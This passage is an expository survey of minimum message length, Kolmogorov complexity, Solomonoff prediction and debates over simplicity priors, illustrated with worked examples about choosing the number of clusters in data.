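The theory is the description of a probabilistic Turing machine, which may have several possible moves at each step, each with a stated probability. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If a move of probability $p$ has a code word of $-\log_2 p$ bits, the length of the string of code words for a run is minus the base-2 logarithm of the run's probability. An ordinary, deterministic machine reads the theory and then reads the string to find out which moves to make.

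They tried this on points scattered in a square. Some of the points might lie along an unknown number of straight line segments, and the rest might be noise. The first part of the message, the theory, gives the number of segments, the rough number of noise points, and the centre, angle and length of each segment. The second part assigns each point to a segment or to the noise. For a point on a segment, it then gives the point's distance along the segment, coded with a uniform distribution, and its distance from the segment, coded with a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3. For a noise point, it gives the full coordinates. The table shows message lengths in bits for two sets of points.

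| Theory | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No line, coordinates only | 317.7 | 317.7 |
| One line | **294.9** | 320.8 |
| Two lines | 298.7 | **309.0** |

For the first set, one line beats two by 3.8 bits, or odds of about 14 to one. For the second set, one line is not an explanation, because a message that uses it is longer than a list of the points. Wallace and Georgeff compared this with a method that accepts a line if enough points lie near it. They argued that a low threshold would accept both the one-line and the two-line theory for each set, while a high threshold would accept only the one-line theory. So no single threshold would give one line for the first set and two for the second.

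They also applied the definition to sequences of letters. One example has seven short words made from the letters A, B and C. Counting the marks that end the words, there are 33 symbols of four kinds, so a plain record takes 66 bits. The theories are machines with a few internal states that could have produced the words, and the number of states corresponds to the number of clusters. The description of the run gets shorter as states are added, up to seven, but the whole message is shortest with four. Messages for one state and for seven are longer than 66 bits, so neither counts as an explanation. Brian Gaines had already picked the four-state machine by judging where the improvement in fit levelled off. In all but one of the other examples they took from him, the shortest message also gave the machine he preferred. In the exception, the shortest message gave a machine with two states, while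 he preferred one with six.

Patrick (1978) used two-part messages to test a less standard kind of hypothesis, Alexander Thom's suggestion that the neolithic builders of stone circles used a precise unit of length and shapes based on Pythagorean triangles. One message encoded survey data on Irish circles using Thom's theory, and another assumed only smooth, roughly circular shapes with no unit. The simpler theory gave the better explanation, although there was some evidence that the builders preferred symmetrical shapes. Earlier analyses with standard statistical methods had reached no definite conclusion.

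For clustering, a probabilistic machine would first pick a class at random and then a measurement from that class. The run includes both choices, so the second part of the message has to state each thing's class, as in the 1968 message. A different machine could draw the measurement directly from the combined density of the mixture. The message would then have no class labels, and its length would be the one that partial assignment achieves. The 1968 message's trouble with overlapping groups therefore comes from the choice of machine, not from the general definition.

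Wallace and Georgeff did not require their machine to be universal. The language for stating theories could be as narrow as the problem allowed.

### A two-part input to a universal machine

Wallace and Dowe (1999), in *Minimum message length and Kolmogorov complexity*, connected MML to universal machines. In their version, the machine prints nothing while it reads the first part of the input. This part programs the machine with a hypothesis, so that it then acts as a decoder for data encoded under that hypothesis. The machine then reads the second part and prints the data. The MML hypothesis is the one given by the first part of the shortest such input.

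Kolmogorov's definition does not require a program to be divided into two parts. The shortest program for a data set may mix general patterns and accidental details inseparably. In a two-part input, the first part must print nothing, which fixes where the hypothesis ends. The shortest two-part input is usually a little longer than the shortest program of any kind, and never shorter. Solomonoff's method does not need the division either, because it forecasts with all the programs at once, giving shorter ones more weight, instead of choosing one.

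In their reply to the discussion of the paper, Wallace and Dowe called this "only a first step" towards linking complexity theory with inference based on coding. They pointed out that no unrestricted Turing machine exists, and that the effect of limited computing resources on the theory still had to be explored.

### The clustering message as a program

A clustering message can be an input of this kind if it begins with a decoder $c$ that makes the machine understand mixtures:

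$$\underbrace{c}_{\text{decoder}}\;\;\underbrace{T,\;w_1,\dots,w_T,\;\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T}_{\text{hypothesis}}\;\;\underbrace{x_1,\;x_2,\;\dots,\;x_n}_{\text{readings}} .$$

The decoder contains the instructions for calculating a normal density, combining the components, and turning code words back into readings. The machine prints nothing until it reaches the readings. The total length is $|c|$ plus the length of the ordinary MML message, so it is an upper limit on the complexity of the data.

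For the 100 things from two groups five standard deviations apart, with readings accurate to 0.1, a plain record would take 700 bits if each reading could be any of 128 values. The 1968 message, including the bits that state the number of classes, takes about 693 bits with one class and 662 with two. If the receiver already knows how to decode mixtures, both messages count as explanations under Wallace and Georgeff's definition, and the two-class message is better.

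On a universal machine, the input must also include the decoder. If the decoder takes 2,000 bits, both inputs are far longer than the plain record, so neither is an explanation. The two-class code saves about 0.65 bits per thing in a large sample, so the sample would need more than 3,000 things to make up for the decoder. The one-class and two-class inputs still differ by 31 bits, because both contain the same decoder.

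Using only mixture models in effect gives every other hypothesis a prior probability of zero. If the second half of the data repeated the first half exactly, a universal machine would need only a short instruction to copy it, whereas the mixture message would encode every reading twice. The mixture message also has no short way to state that the cluster centres are equally spaced, so it would state each one separately.

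The skewed waiting times show the effect on the number of clusters. Normal mixtures can only approximate their distribution, but a short program can state it exactly. If that program were 300 bits longer than the description of two normals, it would give a shorter message after about 10,000 readings. It would need more readings to give a shorter message than a mixture of more normals, but it would eventually do so for any finite number of them. Universal induction avoids the problem of wrongly shaped components as long as a computer can calculate the true distribution.

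Giving up this generality lets us calculate and compare message lengths. For each number of classes, a formula gives the length of the best message to within a fraction of a nit per parameter. On an unrestricted machine, every statement about length holds only up to a constant or a logarithmic term that nobody has worked out. A 31-bit difference between two hypotheses therefore means little if the unknown constant may be larger. In their reply, Wallace and Dowe said they were cautious about the practical use of such inequalities.

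### Vitányi and Li's ideal principle

Instead of restricting the language to make the lengths computable, Vitányi and Li asked what MML and MDL would become if every description were as short as possible. Their ideal principle chooses the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$K(H)+K(D\mid H),$$

where $K(D\mid H)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the data $D$ when the machine already has $H$. The MML message instead uses $-\log_2\Pr(D\mid H)$ for the second part.

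The MML code can be much longer than the shortest program. Suppose $H$ is a fair coin and 1,000 tosses all land heads. Every sequence of 1,000 tosses has probability $2^{-1000}$ under $H$, so the MML code takes 1,000 bits. The shortest program prints 1,000 heads without using $H$, which takes about 17 bits plus a constant.

The ideal principle can fail to reject bad hypotheses. Vitányi and Li compared a fair coin with a biased one, at equal prior probabilities, after a long run of identical results. Bayes's theorem overwhelmingly favours the biased coin, but the two hypotheses tie under the ideal principle because the shortest program for the data has the same length given either one.

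This problem arises for any data $D$. An empty hypothesis has almost no length and leaves $K(D)$ bits for the data. A hypothesis that consists of the data itself takes $K(D)$ bits and leaves nothing to encode. Up to a constant, no two-part message can be shorter than $K(D)$, so these two useless hypotheses always tie for the shortest.

Vitányi and Li therefore restrict the choice to hypotheses for which the data are random. The data are random relative to $H$ if no program that is given $H$ can describe them in fewer than $-\log_2\Pr(D\mid H)$ bits. In other words, $H$ predicts every regularity in the data that a computer could detect. The run of heads is random relative to a coin that always lands heads, but not relative to the fair coin, because a program can describe it in far fewer than 1,000 bits.

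The second condition is that $H$ must be random relative to the prior $P$. Suppose a hypothesis consists of 1,000 binary digits and the prior treats all such hypotheses as equally likely. Naming any of them under this prior takes 1,000 bits, but a much shorter program can print 1,000 zeros, so the all-zeros hypothesis fails the condition. If $P$ is the universal prior, $2^{-K(H)}$, every hypothesis meets the condition.

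If both conditions hold, then

$$K(D\mid H)+K(H)-\alpha\;\le\;-\log_2\Pr(D\mid H)-\log_2P(H)\;\le\;K(D\mid H)+K(H),$$

where $\alpha$ is the combined length of the shortest programs that calculate the prior and the probabilities that $H$ gives to the data. Vitányi and Li call this the fundamental inequality. The middle expression is the length of an MML message when the hypotheses form a list. Among hypotheses that meet both conditions, the one chosen by the ideal principle has a posterior probability of at least $2^{-\alpha}$ times that of the most probable one.

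This result supports a general link between brevity and probability, but it is too loose to decide between hypotheses with similar message lengths. For a mixture of normals, $\alpha$ includes a program for calculating normal densities, which could easily take several hundred bits, so the inequality allows the two methods to disagree about hypotheses whose lengths differ by 31 bits.

The conditions also matter less for MML than for the ideal principle. In MML, a run of 1,000 heads takes 1,000 bits to encode under the fair-coin hypothesis, because the sender cannot switch to a shorter program that ignores the coin. MML therefore rejects the fair coin without a separate test of randomness.

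Vitányi and Li warn against another short cut, stating a hypothesis and then listing only the exceptions to it. Suppose we want a grammar of English from a collection of correct sentences. A grammar that allows every string of letters has a very short description and no exceptions, so it would always be chosen. Similarly, if the second part of a clustering message listed only the things that did not fit any class, one class wide enough to hold everything would always be chosen. The message has to pick out the actual readings from all those that the hypothesis allows, and this makes it longer when the hypothesis allows more.

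Even with the restriction, the ideal principle may not select the true hypothesis. If a fair coin happens to land the same way many times in a row, the principle selects the hypothesis that the coin always lands that way. Vitányi and Li accept this, and say that the principle is concerned only with data, not with true hypotheses. Given perfect data from a complicated source, it may treat them as data from a simpler source with measurement errors.

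### Structure and accident

Kolmogorov suggested a way to divide a description into structure and accident at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. Take a set $A$ of strings that contains the data $D$. We can describe $D$ by first describing the set and then giving the position of $D$ in a list of its members, which takes

$$K(A)+\log_2|A|$$

bits, where $|A|$ is the number of strings in the set. This is never less than $K(D)$, apart from a constant. If it equals $K(D)$, again apart from a constant, the set is a sufficient statistic. At least one always exists, because the set that contains only $D$ qualifies. The sufficient statistic with the shortest description is the Kolmogorov minimal sufficient statistic. It contains all the regularity in the data, and the position in the list is pure accident.

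Suppose that 1,000 tosses of a coin give 700 heads in no particular order. Stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits, and identifying the actual sequence among all those with 700 heads takes another 876. The total of 886 bits is well below the 1,000 needed to record each toss, so the set of sequences with 700 heads is a good candidate for the minimal statistic. With 511 heads, the two parts take 10 and 994 bits, slightly more than 1,000 in total. The number of heads is then part of the accident, and the minimal statistic is the set of all sequences of 1,000 tosses.

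Vitányi and Li proved that when the hypotheses are finite sets of this kind, the minimal sufficient statistic, the ideal principle, and Bayes's theorem with the universal prior all choose the same hypothesis, with ties going to the simplest. They want such a definition because the meaningful part of a painting might be the scene, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest, while Kolmogorov's condition fixes one division regardless of interest. For clustered data, the number of clusters would be part of the structure only if stating it shortened the description.

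When Rissanen raised the sufficient statistic in the 1999 debate, Wallace and Dowe replied that it did not strictly apply to a single finite data set, because it is defined for data that grow without limit. Vitányi and Li do define it for a single string, but only up to a constant. With 1,000 tosses and 511 heads, the two descriptions differ by about four bits, so an unspecified constant could reverse their order. Wallace and Dowe's objection therefore still matters for small samples. They thought that the MML estimate behaves like a sufficient statistic for simple families as the data grow, and that Barron and Cover's results strongly suggest the same for the family of all computable distributions, though nobody could then compute the estimate.

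### Shorter messages on the way to the shortest

The results so far concern the shortest description, but a search passes through many longer ones first. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* (Adriaans and Vitányi, 2009) studies a search that finds successively shorter two-part codes for the same data. It compares this search to solving a jigsaw puzzle. Sorting the pieces by colour helps, because pieces of similar colour often fit together. Sorting them by shape also creates order, but it has to be undone later.

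The model in the shortest two-part code provably has almost the best fit of any model that is no more complex. Fit here means how few bits a program that already has the model could save on the second part of the code. If it could save none, the data are typical of the model. The models found during the search for the shortest code can alternate between good and bad fit, even though each code is shorter than the last.

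The problem comes from models with needlessly long descriptions. Suppose the data have a complexity of 890 bits and a search finds model A, then model B. The table gives lengths in bits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model, as found | 150 | 60 |
| Shortest description of the model | 100 | 60 |
| Data, given the model | 800 | 870 |
| **Two-part code, as found** | **950** | **930** |

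The search moves to B because this saves 20 bits, but it does so only because the search used 50 more bits than necessary to describe A. A program that has model A could save at most 10 of the 800 bits, since otherwise A's shortest description and the data together would take fewer than 890 bits. For B the limit is 40 bits, so B may miss much more of the structure. If the move had saved more than 50 bits, B's limit would have been lower than A's.

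Adriaans and Vitányi prove that a large enough drop in message length guarantees a better fit. They also show that fit always improves if the search describes every model as briefly as possible, but no program can ensure that it does. With a practical code for learning simple automata from examples, as with ideal codes that nobody can compute, they found that a shorter message did not guarantee a better fit unless the drop was large.

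They caution that their results hold for finite sets and computable distributions and do not transfer directly to ordinary statistical families. Those families are narrower because they can't imitate arbitrary programs, but they also include distributions that no computer can calculate, such as a coin with an uncomputable bias. They call the results "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide for work on ordinary models.

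A similar effect occurs in clustering when the second part of the message is wasteful. In the earlier example of 1,000 things from two overlapping groups, the code for the labels is wasteful, so replacing two fully labelled classes with one shortens the message, even though one class describes the population less well.

Split-and-merge programs such as Kasarapu and Allison's don't guard against this, because their formula overstates the message length of some mixtures more than others, especially when clusters overlap. If clusters overlap and a deletion or merger saves only a few bits, the user has reason to keep the earlier mixture and compare the two on new data.

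## Should one choose a single number of clusters or average over several?

Solomonoff's method forecasts with every program and gives shorter programs more weight. MML picks the one hypothesis with the shortest two-part message, so in clustering it yields a single number of clusters. Averaging makes little difference when one message is much shorter than its rivals. In the earlier example of 100 things from two groups five standard deviations apart, the odds for two clusters over one were about two billion to one, so averaging would change almost nothing. Averaging matters more when the messages are nearly equal in length. For the Iris flowers, Kasarapu and Allison's message was only 1.3 bits shorter with four components than with three, so an average over the two would give them weights of about 0.71 and 0.29.

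### Inference and prediction

Wallace and Dowe distinguish inference, whose goal is a general proposition about the process that produced the data, such as "this collection holds two kinds of skull", from prediction, whose goal is a probability distribution over future data. A forecaster does not have to commit to one hypothesis, and the best forecast usually matches none of those under consideration. Vitányi and Li, in *On Prediction by Data Compression*, illustrate this with a coin that has one of two possible biases. The best probability to quote for heads lies between the two, although the coin cannot have that bias.

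Wallace and Dowe choose the hypothesis with the shortest message for inference but advise averaging for prediction, especially when two very different hypotheses have almost the same message length. They also expected a single MML hypothesis to predict well, because the MML estimate resembles the one that minimises the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses, and all biases were equally likely beforehand, the weighted average and the estimate with the smallest expected divergence both give the next toss a 0.333 chance of heads. The Wallace–Freeman estimate found earlier, 0.318, is close to this, but strict MML's 0.25 is not, so their expectation holds better here for the approximation than for strict MML.

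Dowe adds that the hypothesis with the shortest message has the largest weight in the average. This supports choosing that hypothesis less than it seems to, because its weight may still be small.

### A worked example

Suppose the shortest messages with two, three and four clusters take 100, 101 and 104 nits. A hypothesis whose message is $\Delta$ nits longer than the shortest has $e^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the hypothesis with the shortest message, so the relative weights are $1$, $e^{-1}=0.368$ and $e^{-4}=0.018$. Dividing by their sum, 1.386, gives normalized weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

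To see what these weights do to a forecast, suppose the hypotheses are as follows, with a standard deviation of 1 unless stated otherwise:

- **Two clusters.** Half the things centre on 0. The other half centre on 5.37 and have a standard deviation of 1.49.
- **Three clusters.** Half centre on 0, 45 per cent on 5, and 5 per cent on 8.7.
- **Four clusters.** The upper half is the same as with three clusters, but the group around 0 is split in two.

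The predictive density is the weighted sum of the three densities:

$$p(x)=0.72\,p_2(x)+0.27\,p_3(x)+0.01\,p_4(x).$$

The table shows the chance that the next reading is above 9.

| Hypothesis | Message length (nits) | Weight | Chance of a reading above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 100 | 0.72 | 0.4% |
| Three clusters | 101 | 0.27 | 1.9% |
| Four clusters | 104 | 0.01 | 1.9% |
| Weighted average | | | 0.8% |

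Someone who reports only two clusters ignores the 28 per cent chance that there are more, and expects half as many high readings as the evidence supports. Averaging over the hypotheses gives a sum of six different normal curves, although none of the hypotheses has six clusters. The average is a forecast of readings, so its curves should not be counted as separate kinds of thing.

Averaging over the hypotheses risks a small loss in code length to avoid a much larger one. If the three-cluster hypothesis is true, someone who keeps forecasting with the two-cluster hypothesis loses about 0.06 nits per reading, or about 60 nits over the next 1,000. Someone who uses the average, and updates the weights as readings arrive, loses at most $-\ln 0.27\approx1.3$ nits in total, however many readings follow. If the two-cluster hypothesis is true, averaging loses at most 0.33 nits.

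With these hypotheses, an MML user would switch from two clusters to three after about 20 more readings, on average, because the three-cluster message would then be shorter. A fairer comparison is therefore between averaging over the number of clusters and choosing the shortest message again after every reading.

### Forecasting with the shortest description

Poland and Hutter (2005) made that comparison in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. They start with a finite or countably infinite list of probability distributions, with prior weights that add up to at most one. Symbols arrive one at a time, and the forecaster gives a probability for each possible next symbol. They call their method MDL, but on such a list it makes the same choice as MML, since it minimises the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis.

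There are two main ways to forecast with shortest descriptions. The static forecaster finds the hypothesis with the shortest message for the data so far and uses its probabilities to predict what comes next. The dynamic forecaster finds a new shortest message for each possible continuation of the data, and gives a continuation more probability when its message is shorter. The static method is the usual choice in practice because it needs only one search per step.

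Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true distribution. Poland and Hutter bound the expected squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities, summed over all symbols and all future forecasts. The table's last column is for a hypothesis that takes 30 nits to state, a modest length for a mixture of three clusters.

| Forecaster | Upper limit on total squared error | $w=1/1{,}000$ | $w=e^{-30}$ |
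|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | $\ln(1/w)$ | 6.9 | 30 |
| Dynamic, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one | $1/w+\ln(1/w)$ | 1,007 | 11 trillion |
| Static | $21/w$ | 21,000 | 224 trillion |

The first row is Solomonoff's bound in a general form. It is twice the earlier figure because it counts errors for both symbols of a binary sequence. Since $1/w$ is the exponential of the description length, the bounds for shortest descriptions are exponentially larger. These bounds are still finite, so with probability one the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. For any loss between 0 and 1, the average extra loss per forecast also tends to zero.

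One of their examples, restated here with a light bulb, shows where the exponential gap comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable hypotheses: the bulb fails on one of days 1 to 999, or it never fails. In fact it never fails. After 500 days of light, 500 hypotheses remain, and only one of them has the bulb failing the next day, so the weighted average gives failure a chance of 1 in 500. The dynamic forecaster compares only the best single hypothesis for "fails tomorrow" with the best single hypothesis for "still lit", ignoring the other 498 hypotheses in which the bulb is still lit tomorrow. Both have a weight of 1/1,000, so it gives failure a chance of one half, as it does every day through day 999. Its squared errors add up to 499.5, while those of the weighted average add up to about 1.3.

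The gap is not always so damaging. In a second example, the true coin is fair, and the list also contains $N$ biased coins with chances of heads of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, halving the distance to 0.5 each time. All the coins have equal weight. Poland and Hutter report that the static forecaster's squared errors in the chance of heads add up to at least $(N-4)/84$. For $N=1{,}000$ that is about 11.9, against at most 3.5 for the weighted average. Here, however, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. They concede that total error over all time may be the wrong measure of how fast a method converges.

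Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, found conditions under which forecasting coin flips with a single hypothesis has an error bound similar to that of the weighted average. The total error is at most a constant multiple of the true bias's description length if the biases with equally long descriptions are spread fairly evenly, or if the list contains only a few biases. They interpret such conditions as prior knowledge, or as good codes. The choice of code therefore matters more when forecasting with one hypothesis than when averaging.

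All these results require the true distribution to be on the list. The 2006 results also require the data to be independent tosses of a coin. The 2005 bounds do not require independent observations. They extend to continuous data if one upper limit applies to all the densities, which excludes infinitely narrow clusters. Neither set of results applies directly to an ordinary MML clustering program, whose changing list of rounded mixtures almost never includes the true one.

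Vitányi and Li judged shortest programs more favourably, but with a weaker kind of guarantee. Their forecaster picks the continuation that adds least to the length of the shortest program for the data. They proved that, with probability tending to one as the data grow, this is also the continuation that the true source makes most probable. The theorem ignores an unspecified constant, so it does not distinguish between continuations whose probabilities differ by a modest factor. They recommend forecasting long continuations to reduce the constant's influence. They also warn that shortest programs can give very wrong forecasts for untypical data.

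### A posterior over the number of components

A Bayesian can also average over the number of components directly. The posterior probability of $K$ components is

$$\Pr(K\mid x)\;\propto\;\Pr(K)\int p(x\mid\theta,K)\,h(\theta\mid K)\,d\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and component parameters and $h$ is their prior density. The integral averages the likelihood over every possible mixture of $K$ components, whereas an MML message states one of them.

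Each stated parameter makes a message about 0.18 nits longer than the ideal code for the data alone, if the sender rounds each parameter separately. In the worked example, with one measurement per thing, two, three and four normal clusters have 5, 8 and 11 parameters, so the messages are about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.9 nits longer than the ideal codes. Removing this excess changes their weights from 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 to about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The excess comes from stating a definite mixture, so it should not count as evidence against more clusters when the question is only how many there are.

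The integral has no simple formula. Sylvia Richardson and Peter Green made the calculation practical in *On Bayesian Analysis of Mixtures with an Unknown Number of Components* (1997). Their program moves at random among mixtures with different numbers of components. In each round it may propose to split a component, combine two, or add or remove an empty one. It accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that ensures that, in the long run, it visits every mixture in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of time it spends on mixtures with three components therefore estimates the probability that there are three. Its moves resemble those of Snob and of Kasarapu and Allison's program, but those programs search for one best mixture instead of recording how often they visit each.

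Many statisticians instead used Dirichlet process mixtures, which assume infinitely many components, only some of which appear in any sample. These models had more convenient algorithms, but Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison had shown that the posterior number of clusters can fail to converge to the true number as the sample grows. In *Mixture Models With a Prior on the Number of Components* (2018), they showed that many of the same algorithms also work for mixtures with a finite but unknown number of components, so convenience is no longer a reason to assume infinitely many.

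A posterior over the number of clusters shows uncertainty that a single number omits, but it still depends on priors. For the acidity measurements discussed earlier, Celeux and colleagues' preference for three components over four came mostly from their prior on the number, while Kasarapu and Allison's message was shortest with two. Averaging within either analysis would not resolve the disagreement between them. If the component shapes are wrong, the posterior also moves to ever larger numbers of components as data accumulate.

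### The case for naming one number

Wallace and Dowe's main argument for a single hypothesis is that people can use it. In their example of competing hypotheses about molecular bonds, reasoning with a weighted average would be too cumbersome for all but the simplest deductions. A zoologist who has three plausible hypotheses about each of ten collections, and wants to draw a conclusion from all ten, has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations to consider. With one hypothesis for each collection there is only one combination, and the zoologist can return to the alternatives if the conclusion looks doubtful.

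Some descriptions cannot be averaged. Every hypothesis in the worked example gives a probability that the next reading is above 9, so averaging those probabilities makes sense. The same is true of the probability that two particular things belong to the same cluster. For readings of 5 and 9, this is close to one with two clusters and close to zero with three or four, so the average is about 0.72. But the mean of the third cluster is undefined if there are only two clusters, and even among mixtures with three, the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary. Someone who wants to describe a kind, and then look for its cause in sex, age or species, has to start from a particular mixture.

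The argument from decisions is less convincing. A decision needs one action, but the best action may not be the one that suits the most probable hypothesis. Suppose the clusters represent separate animal populations, and that protecting a possible third population carries a loss of 1 unit while leaving a real one unprotected carries a loss of 10. The chance of more than two clusters is 0.28, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 2.8, compared with 1 for protection. The agency should therefore protect the possible third population even though two is the most probable number. Dowe makes a similar point about reporting probabilities instead of bare verdicts. A 5 per cent chance of a heart attack calls for a different response from a 5 per cent chance of light rain, and reporting the probability lets the person who bears the risk decide how to respond.

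Other tasks need a definite classification. A museum curator has to put each skull in one drawer and write one label for it, and an average over two, three and four clusters does not give a number of drawers to prepare. The curator can use the classification with the shortest message and record all three message lengths beside it. If the curator also keeps the other two mixtures, anyone who later needs a forecast can recover the weights from the lengths 100, 101 and 104 and average over all three.

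## Does a shorter message give a reason to believe in fewer clusters?

The weights that someone can recover from the curator's three message lengths are useful only if a short message is a sign of truth. Grünwald (2006), in *Review of 'Statistical and Inductive Inference by Minimum Message Length'*, describes MML as a mathematically precise version of Occam's razor, the maxim that we should not assume more than we need. As advice for keeping theories manageable, the maxim needs little defence. The claim that fewer clusters are more likely to be true needs an argument, and the usual one has four steps:

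1. Every code for hypotheses amounts to a prior.
2. The hypothesis with the shortest two-part message is the most probable one under that prior.
3. A reasonable prior favours simple hypotheses.
4. So the hypothesis with the shortest message deserves more belief than its rivals.

### What a code commits its users to

A code amounts to a prior, since a name of $l$ bits corresponds to a weight of $2^{-l}$. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2007), in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, describe how people might arrive at such a code. The sender and receiver pick a language that both regard as reasonably efficient, in which the theories they are more likely to assert have shorter names, and so they implicitly assert a prior. The weights need not add up to one, and Wallace called them coding probabilities to distinguish them from ordinary priors. He thought a code with short names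 for plausible theories could be an acceptable summary of vague beliefs.

People can use a code without holding the beliefs that match it. A programmer may store every mean and standard deviation as a 32-bit number because computers handle such numbers easily. Describing a second cluster then takes at least 64 more bits, which corresponds to prior odds of about 18 billion billion to one against it. The programmer need not believe those odds. A shorter message is a reason to believe in fewer clusters only if the code's users would defend the probabilities it implies.

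Not every preference for simplicity corresponds to a prior. Belot's *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?* (2017) showed that some simplicity-driven ways of fitting curves have no counterpart in orthodox Bayesian inference.

Bayes's theorem supports the second step when the hypotheses form a list, but the most probable hypothesis is one particular mixture, and the question is how many clusters there are. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised a related difficulty in 1994. Every two-component mixture is also a three-component mixture in which one weight is zero, so "at most three components" can never be less probable than "at most two". They asked how a Bayesian could ever prefer the smaller family.

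Dowe and colleagues answer that the sender first names a family and then a member of it. Naming a member of the larger family takes a longer message, so MML chooses the smaller family unless the extra parameters shorten the rest of the message by more than they add. Dowe and colleagues accept that the larger family still has the higher probability.

Comparing "exactly two" with "exactly three" removes the overlap between the families, but the mixture with the shortest message can still have the less probable number of clusters. Suppose the best two-cluster message takes 100 nits, and five clearly different three-cluster mixtures take 101 nits each. Each of the five is less probable than the two-cluster mixture, but together they are $5e^{-1}\approx1.84$ times as probable. If these are the only candidates, the probability of three clusters is about 65 per cent.

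### A one-digit name for seven clusters

The preference for simple hypotheses is harder to defend, because a new code can make any chosen hypothesis short. In the example of 100 things from two groups five standard deviations apart, stating the two classes takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the message takes about 170. Suppose some seven-cluster mixture fits these data equally well, and its 20 parameters take 60 bits to state.

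We can change the language so that a first digit of 1 names this seven-cluster mixture and ends the description. A first digit of 0 is followed by a description in the old language. This is a valid prefix code, in which every other hypothesis takes one bit more than before. The table gives the lengths in bits.

| | Old language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the two-cluster mixture | 20 | 21 |
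| Stating the seven-cluster mixture | 60 | 1 |
| The data, given either mixture | 170 | 170 |
| **Total with two clusters** | **190** | **191** |
| **Total with seven clusters** | **230** | **171** |

For the same data, the message with two clusters is 40 bits shorter than the one with seven in the old language, but 20 bits longer in the new one. The 20-bit difference corresponds to odds of about a million to one in favor of seven clusters.

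Inventing the new language after seeing the data is cheating, because the receiver could not decode the digit 1 without a definition of the mixture, which would take about 60 bits to send. The sender and receiver must therefore agree on a language beforehand, but this rule does not tell them which one to choose. If a museum had measured the same seven populations the year before, a very short name for that mixture would be sensible. Without such a history, it would be absurd to give one seven-cluster mixture a prior probability of one half. The choice of language depends on zoological knowledge, which coding theory does not supply.

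Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's "grue", which he introduced in 1955. An emerald is grue if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the next one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point about programs. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language with different basic operations, the second program is shorter.

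### How far a change of machine can move the answer

Solomonoff's theory limits this freedom, because the complexities that two universal machines assign never differ by more than a constant, but that constant can be much larger than the differences that decide a clustering. If machine A needs a 200-bit interpreter to run programs written for machine B, and B needs a 300-bit one to run A's programs, then changing machines can change the difference between two hypotheses' description lengths by up to 500 bits. That is enough to reverse both earlier results for 100 things: the 31-bit lead of two classes when the groups are five standard deviations apart, and the 12-bit lead of one class when they are three apart.

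The constant matters less as the amount of data grows. At a distance of five, two classes save about 0.45 bits per thing compared with one, so about 1,100 things would outweigh a change of 500 bits. At a distance of three, even the better code with partial assignment saves only about 0.09 bits per thing, so it would take about 5,500 things.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains why the theorem reassures people more than it should. The complexities per symbol converge if we fix two machines and then let the data grow. But if we choose the machines after the data are fixed, as we would with 217 skulls, the difference between the complexities "can be literally anything".

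One reply is that nobody would use a perverse machine. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* assumes this when it states that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. But it is hard to say which machines are reasonable without judging which hypotheses should be simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to give each universal machine a stable weight, based on how likely the machines are to simulate one another when shorter interpreters are more probable. No such set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that need short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

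Leike and Hutter also showed how much harm a bad choice of universal machine can do. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that predicts the results of its actions with a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to a world where breaking a fixed rule of behaviour ends all reward forever. The agent follows the rule as long as it expects a reward above a small threshold, so it never tests the belief. If the threshold is 1/1,000, the machine with this bias needs an interpreter of only ten bits to run the programs of a good one.

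This result depends on an agent whose beliefs determine what it observes, so it doesn't apply to a clustering program that receives a fixed set of measurements. But a zoologist who is sure that a collection contains two species, and so never measures the teeth that would separate a third, could keep the mistaken belief indefinitely.

### Simplicity as an assumption

If no machine is privileged, perhaps simplicity can still earn its place through success. Solomonoff's forecasts give more weight to shorter programs, and they converge to the true probabilities whenever a computer can calculate these. This looks like a proof that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

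- Solomonoff's forecasters prefer simple, compressible sequences.
- These forecasters are reliable in essentially every case.
- So forecasters that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

He then uses a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. A distribution is effective if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below. The theorem shows that the set of Solomonoff's forecasters, across all universal machines, is the same as the set of Bayesian averages over all effective distributions, across all effective priors that give each distribution some weight. Describing the forecasters in the second way makes the argument much less impressive, because it then shows only that forecasters that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

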